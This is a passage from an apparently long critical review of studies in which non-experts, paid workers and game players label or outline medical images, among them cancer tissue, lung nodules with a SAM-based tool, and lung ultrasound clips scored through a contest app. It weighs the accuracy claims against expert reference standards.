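The 90% result also shows that the H&E images contain more information than the pathologists used. The network received labels based on the protein images, but not the images themselves, and still beat the pathologists' 83%. However, it was trained on thousands of these labelled cells, and the pathologists were not. All the tissue came from eight small samples (cores) stained together, so the network might do worse on slides from another hospital.

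Only the non-experts had labelled enough cells to train a network, so the researchers couldn't test whether pathologists' labels would have produced a better one. They propose training future software on a large crowd-labelled set and then refining it on a small set with marker-based labels, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether the crowd really matched the pathologists

Klöckner and colleagues conclude that non-experts performed about as well as pathologists. Their reference standard makes this claim stronger than most similar claims, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

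The game had no bucket for about 1,200 of the 8,045 items, which were other cells, such as plasma cells or cells of the blood vessel lining, or weren't cells at all. The reported accuracies fit the per-type results only if the scoring left these items out. If they had counted as errors, the non-experts' accuracy would have been about 69%. The pathologists' accuracy would have fallen by a similar amount, but Klöckner and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists could probably have recognised many of these cells if the game had allowed it. Software that has to label every cell on a slide would need to label these cells too.

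Players could choose "I don't recognize this cell" from a help menu, but they did so only 914 times. All 914 were on items that belonged in none of the buckets, which the researchers take as a sign of good judgement. But if players saw such items in proportion to their number, they put more than 95% of them into a bucket. Oddly, nobody chose the option for a real fibroblast, even though players often got fibroblasts wrong. The way the game recorded answers may therefore partly explain why all 914 were on items that belonged in no bucket.

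The groups were also scored on different sets of cells, since non-experts labelled all 8,045 and pathologists only 1,700. Adjusting for the mix of cell types leaves the accuracies at 82%, 83% and 83%, but within each type the pathologists' cells may have been easier or harder than the rest. The researchers could have compared the groups on the 1,700 cells that both had labelled.

The smaller set also makes the pathologists' results less precise. If it had the usual mix of cell types, it contained about 160 fibroblasts, and the 95% confidence interval for the pathologists' sensitivity of 51% runs from about 43% to 59%. The non-experts' result equals the lower end of that range, so pathologists may be up to 16 percentage points better at identifying fibroblasts, or no better at all.

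Each crowd label also combined a median of 16 answers, compared with five for each pathologist label. The result is therefore weak evidence of how one lay player would compare with one pathologist, especially as accuracy varied more among non-experts. And the pathologists had to judge tiny crops on a phone, while at work they can see the surrounding tissue, which would have helped with some of the misclassified cells.

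Five of the study's 16 authors list ChangeGamers as an affiliation, including the first author and one of the two senior authors, yet the paper declares no conflicts of interest. This doesn't make the data wrong, but a replication by researchers with no connection to the game would be more convincing.

### Medical students and rare cell types

Other researchers have asked people with some medical training to label a wider range of cells. For *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) recruited 32 medical students and graduates and seven pathologists to label nuclei in H&E slides from 125 breast cancer patients. They produced a public collection of more than 220,000 annotations. The students and graduates did most of the labelling, and coordinators corrected about half of the main dataset with a pathologist's guidance. The researchers measured the students' and graduates' accuracy on separate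 images that several people had labelled and no pathologist had corrected.

The students' combined labels had an AUC of 0.93 when every nucleus counted equally, but only 0.75 when every type of nucleus counted equally. The first figure depends mainly on common types, such as tumour cells. Amgad and colleagues conclude that non-pathologists are reliable only for common, visually distinctive cells. Tilly tested only three common types, so its results were likely to be closer to the higher figure.

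Fibroblasts were a problem here too, partly because people overlooked them. At least 16 students and graduates marked 53% of the immune cells, but only 21% of the fibroblasts, which are paler and more scattered. Accuracy rose until about six people had labelled each image, though cells in the stroma needed more people.

Agreement was similar to that in Tilly, with an alpha of 0.60 among students and 0.66 among pathologists for broad groups of cells. The reference standard was weaker because it came from pathologists who had seen only the H&E images, with their answers combined using Dawid and Skene's method. If they misread fibroblasts as often as the pathologists in Tilly did, some of the reference answers were wrong, and students who made the same mistakes were marked correct. Amgad and colleagues suggest using antibody stains as a more objective standard for cell types that are hard to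 identify.

They also tested the effect of software suggestions. Participants first labelled images without help, then saw suggested outlines and cell types that they could accept or replace. Students changed their answers more than pathologists did after seeing the suggestions (the kappa between each person's answers with and without suggestions was 0.74 for students and 0.87 for pathologists). The suggestions seemed to help the students, as the AUC of their combined labels rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because everyone did the unaided images first. The pathologists who set the standard also saw suggestions, which could have drawn both groups towards the same answers.

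*A panoptic segmentation dataset and deep-learning approach for explainable scoring* later merged NuCLS with an earlier collection to create PanopTILs, a dataset for counting immune cells in tumours. *QuTILs* trained an immune-cell counter partly on PanopTILs and describes the dataset as "crowd-sourced pathologist annotations", although medical students had produced many of the labels. Evaluating such a program therefore requires tracing its training labels back to the people who made them.

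### Cell Slider

Antibody stains can also make the crowd's task easier, because judging a colour takes less knowledge than identifying a cell. Cell Slider, a public website that opened in October 2012, showed volunteers breast cancer tissue stained for the oestrogen receptor, a protein. Tumours with this protein often respond to drugs that block the hormone oestrogen. *Crowdsourcing the General Public for Large Scale Molecular Pathology Studies in Cancer* (Candido dos Reis, Lynn and colleagues, 2015) reports that by June 2014, 98,293 people had visited the site and made more than 1.9 million classifications of images from 12,326 tissue cores.

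Volunteers saw one small part of a core at a time. They first decided whether it contained cancer cells. If it did, they estimated how many there were, what share were stained and how strongly. The tutorial was brief, and volunteers received no feedback. Half of them scored six images or fewer.

A pathologist had already scored 3,082 of the cores and found cancer cells in 69% of them. The volunteers' combined estimate of the number of cancer cells gave an AUC of 0.95 for detecting cancer. When one estimated cancer cell was enough to call a core cancerous, sensitivity was 99% and specificity was 31%. Requiring ten cells lowered sensitivity to 97% but raised specificity to 77%. Volunteers often mistook stained normal cells or flaws in the image for cancer. Weighting their estimates by skill didn't improve the results.

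The volunteers did better at judging the stain. Among cores in which both the crowd and the pathologist had found cancer, the AUC for oestrogen-receptor status was 0.97. The usual cut-off gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98%, because volunteers tended to give lower scores than the pathologist. A slightly lower cut-off would have made both figures 94%, but the researchers would have needed the pathologist's answers to find this out.

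The 0.97 overstates the crowd's performance because a pathologist had already removed the cores without cancer. At the one-cell threshold, the crowd saw cancer in 2,769 cores, and the pathologist found none in 648 of them. A project without a pathologist would have included receptor scores for those 648. On another 2,842 tumours, the AUC against recorded receptor status was only 0.83. Candido dos Reis and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the comparison, since many of those records came from whole tumour sections, and a small core may not represent the rest of the tumour.

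The labels were still good enough for the study's main purpose of relating the receptor to survival in a large group of patients. With the crowd's labels, estimated 15-year survival was 78% for patients with receptor-positive tumours and 72% for those with receptor-negative ones, compared with 79% and 71% with the pathologists' labels. Scattered errors make such a difference between groups smaller but don't remove it. For an individual patient, however, a wrong label could mean the wrong treatment.

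The crowd may not have saved much work. The pathologist took ten hours to score the 3,082 cores. At that rate, one person could have scored all 12,326 in about 40 hours, while the crowd took 20 months.

### Better training for the same task

Cancer Research UK, which had helped to create Cell Slider, then tried to reduce the false alarms. In *Crowdsourcing for translational research*, Lawson, Robinson-Vyas and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers and paid online workers an entire core under a grid of 36 squares and asked them to mark the squares that contained cancer. All participants read a 10-to-15-minute tutorial. Some also saw annotated examples, practised with right-or-wrong feedback, or did both.

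With the tutorial alone, individuals had an average sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 66%. Examples and feedback together raised the F1 score from 0.70 to about 0.75. But feedback mainly made people more likely to report cancer, much as compulsory training had in one of the retinal studies, so it was poorly suited to a crowd that already reported cancer too often.

Combining answers helped more. The crowd's AUC was 0.90 to 0.95 on four sets of lung, bladder and oesophageal cancer images, and adding people beyond the first five to ten made little difference. In three of the four sets, the crowd's majority label agreed with the experts' majority label more closely than the experts agreed with one another.

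This last comparison favours the crowd, because majority voting had removed individual mistakes from both majority labels but not from the single experts' answers. A fairer test would have compared each expert with the majority of the other experts. Each set also had only ten images, and squares from the same image aren't independent tests.

### Project Discovery

The largest of these microscopy games dealt with healthy biology rather than cancer. It used images from the Human Protein Atlas, a research project that photographs cells to show where each human protein is located, such as in the nucleus or the outer membrane. *Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science* (Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues, 2018) reports that 322,006 people sorted these images in Project Discovery, a small game inside the online space game EVE Online, and produced tens of millions of annotations.

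An image can need several labels because about half of all human proteins occur in more than one part of the cell. *Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition* (Ouyang, Winsnes and colleagues, 2019) measured performance by calculating an F1 score for each location and averaging them, so a rare location counted as much as a common one. Experts scored 0.71 on a similar but not identical set of images. The best programs in a public contest scored between about 0.56 and 0.59, which the paper describes as more than 20% better than the players' results, so the players must have scored below about 0.5.

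Hundreds of thousands of players fell well short of experts on a task with many categories, and software overtook the players within about a year of the game's publication. Experts had labeled the contest images, but some software research used player labels. For example, *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Artificial Intelligence for Classification of Protein Localization Patterns* used 20,000 images that EVE Online players had sorted into 13 locations.

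## Outlines of nuclei, organs and lung nodules

In Tilly, a yellow dot showed players which cell to judge, but an annotator who outlines an object has to find it and decide where it ends. Doctors need outlines to tell whether a lump is growing and to aim radiotherapy, and developers need them to train software that draws outlines automatically.

Nearly every outline is slightly wrong, whereas a cell label is either right or wrong, and an average Dice score can hide what kind of errors the outlines contain. Suppose one crowd scores 0.85 on each of 100 lung nodules, while another scores 0.94 on 90 of them and 0 on the other ten. Both average about 0.85, but the first crowd drew slightly inaccurate edges and the second missed ten nodules entirely. Researchers therefore need to report complete misses separately from the average.

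Workers often outline the wrong structure. In the airway study mentioned earlier, about 30% of the workers' outlines were unusable, according to Heim's doctoral thesis, *Large-scale medical image annotation with quality-controlled crowdsourcing*. The workers had drawn around other structures, such as blood vessels, by mistake rather than to cheat. Those who could draw freehand were also less accurate than those who could only place ellipses.

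Outlining also takes much longer than labeling. BioGames players sorted more than two cells per second, while experts in *Real-time near infrared artificial intelligence using scalable non-expert crowdsourcing in colorectal surgery* took an average of 120 seconds to outline the bowel and abdominal wall in one frame of surgical video. By the study's estimate, using a crowd to annotate the training images saved 902 hours of expert time. Compared with the experts' outlines, the crowd's had an average F1 score (equivalent to Dice when calculated over pixels) of 0.86 for bowel and 0.79 for abdominal wall. The standard deviations, 0.20 and 0.26, are large enough that the crowd must have outlined some frames badly.

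### Cell nuclei

In *Crowdsourcing Image Annotation for Nucleus Detection and Segmentation in Computational Pathology*, Irshad, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) tested finding nuclei and outlining them as separate tasks, using H&E images of kidney cancer. They hired workers of three skill levels through CrowdFlower, a rival of Mechanical Turk. The crowd and an automatic program annotated 810 images, trained research fellows annotated more than 450, and pathologists located nuclei in 80 and outlined them in 63.

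| F1 score against the pathologists | Finding nuclei | Outlining nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellows | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Crowd, by skill level | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Automatic program | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The research fellows were clearly better than the crowd at finding nuclei, but no better than the crowd's most skilled workers at outlining them. Everyone's outlines agreed rather poorly with the pathologists'. Nuclei are small, so an error of a pixel or two greatly reduces agreement, and the pathologists' own outlines may have varied too.

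How the program compared with the crowd depended on the reference standard. Against the pathologists, it did about as well as the best workers. Against the research fellows' outlines, which covered many more images, it scored 0.52 and the crowd 0.62 to 0.65. Taken alone, the first comparison could suggest that crowds are unnecessary for this task, and the second that they are clearly worth paying for.

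Workers did best on images of 400 by 400 pixels and significantly worse on images of 600 by 600 and 800 by 800. At the same magnification, the largest images contain about four times as many nuclei as the smallest, so workers may have become tired or careless. Cutting slides into small pieces is an easy remedy, although it removes surrounding tissue that can help identify a cell.

Annotators can also do better with more informative images. In 2023, Deng and colleagues asked three lay annotators to outline several types of kidney cell, some of them hard to tell apart by shape. The lay annotators could see fluorescent markers that attach to particular molecules in the cells, while two experienced pathologists saw only ordinary stained tissue. Deng and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.85 with the lay annotators' labels and 0.70 with the pathologists'.

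This suggests, as the Tilly study's marker-based labels did, that much of the difficulty lies in the image. It doesn't show that lay people read tissue better than pathologists, because the two groups had different evidence. Pathologists with the same markers might have done better still. The drawback is that a laboratory has to prepare the extra images for every slide that lay people annotate.

### Livers and kidneys

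An abdominal CT scan is a stack of slices, and the liver runs through many of them. Rather than pay workers to trace it on each one, Heim, Roß and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale medical image annotation with crowd-powered algorithms*, had software draw first. The method has four steps:

1. A statistical shape model, a program based on how livers typically vary in shape, outlines the liver on every slice.
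2. Mechanical Turk workers look through successive slices and click on those where the outline seems wrong.
3. Workers correct those outlines by moving, adding or deleting points.
4. A pixel-wise majority vote combines the corrected outlines.

Heim and colleagues conclude that the crowd found and corrected bad outlines about as well as engineers with relevant experience, medical students and radiologists. Crowd workers took longer on each slice, but many could work at once.

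The evidence is stronger for finding bad outlines than for correcting them. When each group voted on which outlines were wrong, the groups made similar numbers of misses and false alarms. But the experts corrected only ten slices, and Heim compared their individual outlines with the crowd's combined ones, which favours the crowd. Individual workers' outlines varied more than the experts', and some of their mistakes showed that they didn't know the anatomy.

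Cychnerski and Dziubich compared students with a medical education, students without one and three nephrologists (kidney doctors) on 156 MR images of kidneys. They combined the outlines by pixel-wise majority vote and report that the result matched the quality of individual experts' outlines. Their best mean average precision was 94%, which isn't equivalent to a Dice score of 0.94. It usually reflects how many objects an annotator finds with enough overlap, so it can be high even if the edges are rough. Radiologists would have been a harder test than nephrologists, who treat kidney disease rather than read scans for a living.

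Both projects needed repeated work to get accurate outlines, since a vote requires several people to outline the same thing. Heim's thesis tests a less laborious check based on how a worker moves the mouse. Someone who traces carefully moves along an edge, at right angles to the direction in which the brightness changes. Heim recorded workers' movements on images with known outlines and trained a program to predict each outline's Dice score from them. The program could then give careful outlines more weight on images without known outlines.

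This method worked better and cost less than existing methods on everyday photographs of objects such as cars and cats. It may transfer poorly to medical images because it detects carelessness more directly than lack of knowledge. A worker who carefully traces a blood vessel instead of an airway probably moves the mouse in much the same way as one who traces the airway.

### Volunteers, paid workers and players on one task

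*Crowdsourcing image segmentation for deep learning* (Spicher, Wesemeyer and Deserno, 2023) compared three kinds of crowd on the same photographs of eyes, taken from the front. The task was to outline the sclera, the white of the eye, although the abstract refers to fundus images, which show the retina. Almost anyone can recognise the sclera, so the experiment mainly tested how carefully people worked and how well they understood the instructions.

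The volunteers were students, trainees and university staff who had answered an email. The paid workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned ten cents per outline, with a two-minute limit for each. The players, also recruited by email, met on video calls in groups of four to six and played Dr. Columbus, in which each person claims territory on the sclera before opponents can cut them off. Each of the three crowds supplied four outlines for each of 50 photographs. The researchers later dropped two photographs because the expert's outlines were inaccurate.

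| | Volunteers | Paid workers | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outlines | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Outlines combined with STAPLE | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Neural network trained on the combined outlines | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are median F-scores against expert outlines. Spicher and colleagues call the measure a boundary F-score, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with the Dice scores in other studies.

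Combining the paid workers' outlines made them much worse. About 7% of these workers misunderstood the task and outlined the iris or the whole eye, and another 2.5% of the outlines looked deliberately wrong. Spicher and colleagues think STAPLE gave the bad outlines too much weight. With four outlines per photograph, STAPLE had little chance of doing better when two or more were bad, because agreement alone doesn't show which pair is right.

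Yet the network trained on those combined outlines scored 0.74 on new photographs, well above the 0.54 scored by the outlines it learned from. The network in the Tilly study showed no such improvement over its crowd. The paid workers' mistakes may have been more varied than those of Tilly's players, and so easier for a network to average out. The scores of 0.74 and 0.54 come from different photographs, though, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

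The three groups worked under different conditions, so the table is not a reliable ranking of volunteering, pay and play. The volunteers belonged to a university and could take as long as they liked. The paid workers needed no qualifications, and the system paid them automatically without checking their work. The players gained points for covering the sclera and lost points for straying outside the expert's outline, so the game in this form needs photographs that an expert has already outlined. Paid work was the fastest, taking 49 minutes from start to finish, compared with 28 hours for the volunteers.

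### From tracing to pointing

In the liver study, workers could skip the slices where the software had already done well. Other projects have left nearly all of the drawing to software. EyeWire, an online game that Sebastian Seung's laboratory launched in 2012, uses electron-microscope images of a mouse's retina. Software divides the images into small fragments, and the player follows one nerve cell through the tissue by clicking on the fragments that belong to it. By 2018, players had helped to reconstruct almost 400 ganglion cells, the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. This figure doesn't measure the players' accuracy, but tracing that many branching cells by hand would have been an enormous job. Volunteers in Etch a Cell, a Zooniverse project, instead drew around the membrane of the cell nucleus by hand, slice by slice.

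In some projects, non-experts only rate outlines that software has drawn. For *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections*, software outlined livers on CT scans and a non-expert rated every outline. An expert also rated and corrected a random sample of about 10% (nine scans).

*Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests pointing in more detail. Its tool, Hi-Seg, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program trained on 11 million ordinary photographs. The annotator clicks inside a nodule, and SAM draws a boundary. The annotator then left-clicks on any part of the nodule that the boundary leaves out, or right-clicks on anything else it includes. SAM redraws the boundary after each click until the annotator accepts it, typically after two or three clicks.

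Five people used the tool: a radiologist with 12 years of experience, a fifth-year medical student and three people without medical training from a mathematics institute. The radiologist taught these three about CT scans and nodules for an hour and a half and gave them feedback on practice outlines. Everyone then practised with the tool for an hour and a half. In the main test, they outlined 1,019 nodules, each in three views, once by hand and once with Hi-Seg, four weeks apart.

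| | Dice score, by hand | Dice score, Hi-Seg | Seconds per nodule, by hand | Seconds per nodule, Hi-Seg | Failures, by hand | Failures, Hi-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.853 | 0.865 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Medical student | 0.842 | 0.852 | 25.3 | 17.5 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Non-medical annotators (average) | 0.811 | 0.841 | 22.2 | 16.4 | 3.5% | 3.7% |

The average Dice score with Hi-Seg was almost 0.85. Scores rose by about 0.03 for the non-medical annotators and 0.01 for the radiologist. Dong and colleagues give these gains as 3.8% and 1.4%, which are percentages of the starting scores. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.042 to 0.023, and the non-medical annotators also became about a quarter faster.

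Failures, which Dong and colleagues define as a Dice score of 0.5 or less, didn't become rarer. Hi-Seg seems to have improved the outlines of nodules that people had already located correctly, but not to have helped them recognise the ones they would otherwise have got wrong.

### What the clicks contribute

Without any clicks, SAM had a Dice score of 0.45. One click from a person raised it to 0.65, and the full process of clicking and correcting raised it to 0.85. A single click placed by a computer using the correct outline also gave 0.65, so people were no better than the computer at choosing the first point. Most of their further contribution came from noticing errors in SAM's boundary and clicking in the right place to fix them.

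This takes some practice. When a nodule touches the lining of the lung, for example, SAM tends to include tissue outside the nodule. During training, the radiologist clicked some distance from where the nodule met the lining and removed only part of the excess, but later clicked exactly there and removed all of it at once. In another demonstration, the radiologist needed 14 clicks on the first attempt at an image and three by the sixth, although part of the improvement must come from having seen the image before.

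When software draws the outline, the annotator needs a steady hand less than the ability to find the nodule and recognize when the proposed boundary is wrong. Accepting a boundary takes less effort than drawing one, so a tired or hurried annotator can easily approve a bad one. The study of school students reading knee X-rays, described later, directly examines this kind of over-reliance on AI.

Using the same software could also reduce the benefit of combining several people's outlines. People who trace by hand usually make different small errors along the edge, but people who accept the same boundary from SAM all share its errors. Dong and colleagues didn't combine outlines, so they couldn't measure this effect.

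### Nodules without a clear edge

Ground-glass nodules are faint, hazy patches whose texture resembles the normal lung around them. The non-medical annotators' outlines of these nodules failed 20% of the time when drawn by hand and 22% with Hi-Seg, compared with about 2% for solid nodules with either method. Averaged over all five people, the Dice score for ground-glass nodules was about 0.69 with or without the tool.

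The radiologist failed on one of these 53 nodules by hand and two with Hi-Seg, while the medical student failed on six in both rounds. Dong and colleagues write that both outlined the nodules accurately, but the student's 11% failure rate is too high to call accurate. It suggests that five years of medical school aren't enough for this task.

Dong and colleagues propose that non-medical annotators draw the first outlines while radiologists supervise them and take over difficult cases such as ground-glass nodules. Amgad and colleagues had also assigned tasks by expertise in an earlier project on breast cancer tissue. The Hi-Seg results partly support this division of labour. Ground-glass nodules made up 5% of the nodules but about 31% of the non-medical annotators' failures. Giving all of them to a radiologist would lower the annotators' failure rate to about 2.7%, but more than two-thirds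 of the failures would remain, and someone would first have to identify the ground-glass nodules.

### How far the nodule result goes

Three people are too few to count as a crowd, and a radiologist instructed these three personally, which an anonymous online worker would rarely get. Their Dice scores with Hi-Seg also differed a good deal, at 0.868, 0.828 and 0.818 on the larger of the two test sets (885 nodules). The best of them slightly outscored the radiologist, who had 0.863. With so few people, replacing one could noticeably change the average.

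The reference outlines may also favour Hi-Seg. A program drafted the outline of each test nodule by following changes in brightness, and a radiologist then checked the draft and redrew it if it was unsatisfactory. SAM's edges may be closer to that program's than freehand edges are. If so, some of the gain from Hi-Seg reflects agreement between two programs, which could help explain why even the radiologist scored higher with the tool. The radiologist who checked the reference outlines and the one who took part in the test both had 12 years of experience. If they were the same person, the radiologist's score partly measures consistency with their own earlier judgements.

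The test was also easier than reading a whole scan. Every image was a slice through the middle of a nodule, so the annotators knew there was something to find. A radiologist looking for cancer has to search hundreds of slices, most of which show no nodule. The easier test also affects the comparison with fully automatic programs, the best of which scored 0.75 on the 885 nodules. The non-medical annotators scored higher even when they drew the outlines by hand, but the programs had been trained on a collection in which the typical nodule was half as wide.

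## Lung ultrasound labelled through a contest app

In the nodule study, a radiologist taught three people without medical training and corrected their practice outlines. DiagnosUs, an iPhone app from the Boston company Centaur Labs, trains hundreds of strangers at once, and more cheaply. It shows them the right answer on some images and discards the opinions of people who score badly. Doctors in Boston tested it on lung ultrasound videos.

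### B-lines and the three labels

On a lung ultrasound, the lining of the lung appears as a bright line across the image. B-lines are bright streaks that start at this line, run to the bottom of the image and move with the lining as the patient breathes. They suggest fluid in the lung, often from heart failure, although pneumonia and inflammatory lung disease also produce them. More and thicker streaks generally mean more severe disease.

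*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators to label each six-second clip as having no B-lines, one or more discrete B-lines (separate, thin streaks), or confluent B-lines (a thicker bright band). The most severe finding at any point in the clip determines its label, so an annotator who misses a brief streak can mislabel the whole clip.

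### How the app works

A contest in the lung study ran as follows:

1. The user opens the free app and can read tutorial cases explained in plain language.
2. The app shows clips in random order, and the user picks a label for each.
3. If the app has an answer for a clip, it reveals it immediately. Otherwise it only thanks the user, who can't tell beforehand which clips have answers.
4. Users' results on the clips with answers determine their ranking, and the best win cash.
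5. The same results give each user a quality score, which is the share they got right among the last 50 such clips. It stays at zero until they have labelled 25 of them.
6. The app discards any opinion from a user whose score was below 80% at the time. The crowd label is the majority vote of the remaining opinions.

The filter works on individual opinions, so a user's opinions start to count if the user improves and stop counting if the user gets careless. It also measures skill at the task itself, whereas 16% of the papers that Ørting and colleagues surveyed screened workers by their general platform rating, which was a poor guide in the 2013 retinal study.

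The app picked clips with answers so that each of the three labels was equally likely. Someone who always answered "no B-lines" would therefore have scored about 33% and failed the filter.

The set of labelled clips used to teach and score users also grew during the contest. An unlabelled clip joined the set with a crowd label once one answer led by three votes or the clip had 15 opinions. By the end, 91% of the labels in the set (1,991 of 2,186) came from the crowd. This saves expert time, but if the crowd mislabels a clip, the app teaches the mistake to later users and lowers the scores of those who get it right. No expert labelled those 1,991 clips, so nobody knows how often this happened.

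### The crowd against six experts

The study used 2,384 clips from 203 emergency patients. Six experts (four emergency doctors with ultrasound training, a radiologist and a sonographer) each labelled 195 training clips and 198 test clips. The two sets came from different patients. The experts' majority label was the reference standard, with ties broken at random. Over eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions. The filter kept about a third of these, from 114 users. People who reported medical experience supplied 65% of the opinions it kept.

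| Reference label | Test clips | Average expert agreed | Crowd agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| All clips, leaving out the expert's own vote | 198 | 80.8% | 87.4% |

The difference between 85.0% and 87.9% could easily be chance (P = 0.15). But the 85.0% overstates the experts' accuracy, because each of them helped to set the standard. Suppose three of five experts choose "no B-lines" and two choose "discrete". If the sixth also chooses "discrete", the vote is tied, and that expert has an even chance of matching the standard despite disagreeing with most of the others.

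Duggan and colleagues therefore also compared each expert with the majority opinion of the other five. They compared the crowd with each of the six resulting standards and averaged the results. The experts' agreement fell by about four percentage points and the crowd's by half a point, leaving the crowd clearly ahead (P < 0.001).

This scores the experts more fairly, but each crowd label on the test clips still combined about 41 opinions, while each expert answered alone. The researchers could have pooled three experts and scored them against the other three, but they didn't report such a test.

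After seeing about 75 test clips, individual users agreed with the six-expert standard on 80% to 81% of clips. The average expert agreed with it on 85.0%, or on 80.8% when each expert's own vote is left out of the standard. Duggan and colleagues write that users generally didn't reach the level of the average expert. That is true by the first figure, but by the second a practised user may have been about as good as a single expert. The comparison is rough, since people who kept playing may have been better from the start. A user who answered "no B-lines" every time would have agreed with the standard on 70% of the clips.

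### Where the crowd went wrong

The crowd recognised only half of the clips with discrete B-lines, which are the subtle cases. These clips accounted for 18 of its 24 disagreements with the standard. If the three labels are weighted equally, the crowd's average agreement is 76.1%, slightly below the experts' 78.2%. If each expert's own vote is also left out of the standard, the crowd is ahead again, at 76.9% against 71.2%.

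Taking the majority label discarded useful information in the votes. The share of users who answered "discrete" separated clips with that label from the rest with an AUC of 0.95, so a lower threshold for "discrete" would probably have found more of them, but with some false alarms.

Adding people would not have helped much. In random samples of the filtered opinions, seven per clip gave nearly the same agreement with the standard as all of them. If errors had been independent, they would have largely cancelled out among 41 people, so the plateau at 88% means that users made the same mistakes, that the standard was wrong on some clips, or both.

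The expert standard is open to doubt, because the six experts were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test clips. On average, 89% of them agreed on clips where the crowd matched the standard, but only 60% did on clips where it didn't. Some of the crowd's apparent errors may therefore be on clips with no clear answer. Duggan and colleagues say there is no established standard for B-lines beyond expert opinion, so the study can't show whether the crowd or the experts judged those clips better.

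The test clips also received more opinions than the 1,991 unlabelled clips, where three matching opinions were enough to settle a label. The study doesn't report how accurate this stopping rule would have been on the test clips.

The contest paid $1,100 in prizes, or about one cent per opinion, excluding whatever the company would charge a customer. The experts took an average of 1.7 hours each to label 393 clips. At that pace, one expert could have labelled the whole collection in about ten hours, and a panel of six would have needed about 60 hours in total. The crowd's advantage is therefore largest for projects that would otherwise need a panel.

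### Drawing B-lines

Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation*, asked users to draw a line along each B-line in still frames from the same patients. Users also marked each confluent band with a single line down its middle, so the task tested whether they could count and place B-lines rather than trace their edges.

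An ordinary Dice score doesn't work for thin lines, which may share no pixels even when they are almost in the same place. The researchers devised a variant called Dice-H, which pairs the lines in two drawings and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarity depends on the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on either line lies from the other line. On an image scaled to 100 units in each direction, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, and a distance of 5 or more gives 0. Dice-H is twice the sum of the similarities divided by the total number of lines in both drawings. If the reference has two lines and a user draws three, with two of them 1 and 2 units off, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the score is 2 × 1.4 / 5 = 0.56. In the game, the app gave partial credit up to a distance of 10 to avoid discouraging people.

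In 60 hours of contests, 214 users made 21,154 drawings. Jin and colleagues filtered these much more strictly than in the first study. For each of the 200 test frames, they used only the five drawings by the users with the best recent scores, which left 7% of the drawings of those frames. They kept each line that appeared in at least three of the five drawings and averaged its position.

The crowd's drawings had a mean Dice-H of 0.755, compared with 0.643 for individual experts, and the crowd's line counts were also closer to the experts' average. Each of the five experts was scored against the other four. But the crowd's drawings were again pooled, and pooling the experts' drawings would probably have raised their score too.

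### Filtering, feedback and prizes

Everyone in the two lung studies received feedback and could win prizes, and neither study reports the crowd's accuracy without the filter. The studies therefore cannot show which part of the system matters most.

*Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (McNeil, Parks and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to separating the parts. In this experiment, DiagnosUs users outlined skin damage caused by transplanted immune cells attacking the patient's tissue. The researchers randomly assigned users to see the expert's outline after one image in four or one in 14, then combined the users' outlines by pixel-wise majority vote.

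| Crowd | Outlines per image | Dice score | Error in skin area |
|---|---|---|---|
| More feedback | 17 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Less feedback | 17 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Less feedback, larger crowd | 32 to 35 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Less feedback, best five users only | 5 | 0.8 | 9% |

Choosing the five users with the best record improved the crowd's outlines, but doubling the crowd's size did not. This is fairly direct evidence for filtering users by their record, since the three crowds given less feedback came from the same pool and worked under the same conditions.

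The effect of feedback is harder to interpret. In the skin study, the group with more feedback did better, yet the 37 users whom the researchers could follow over 100 test images didn't improve with practice. Feedback may have helped early on, before the first measurement. Or users may have learned about particular patients from it, because at least 16 of the 22 patients with affected skin in the test set also appeared in the photographs used for feedback. Individual users appeared to improve in both lung studies, but dropouts could explain some of that. Every user in the skin study received some feedback, so the experiment shows the effect of more feedback rather than of having any.

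Duggan and colleagues suggested accepting crowd labels when users agree and sending only disputed clips to experts. When at least 80% of users agreed on a lung clip, their label matched the standard 96% of the time. A project would have to test this approach on its own images first, because in the study of skin photographs, disagreement among users didn't predict how accurate their combined outline was.

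Known-answer items can also correct people instead of excluding them. In Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, DiagnosUs users looked at white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate leukaemia. The researchers used each person's estimates on known-answer cells to correct that person's other estimates:

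ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the user's estimate and q the corrected one. An α below 1 tones down overconfidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, for example, an estimate of 80% becomes 67%. A negative β corrects a habit of reporting blasts too often.

On 300 test cells, a majority vote of yes-or-no answers and an average of the uncorrected probabilities were each right 88% of the time. Correcting the probabilities raised the accuracy of their average to 97%. Before correction, the crowd found every blast but also labelled 23% of the other cells as blasts. Correction cut that to 6%. So a few known answers can remove a crowd's shared bias towards one answer, but not a shared error caused by a particular misleading image. The images were relatively clear-cut because the researchers had kept only cells on which three specialists agreed.

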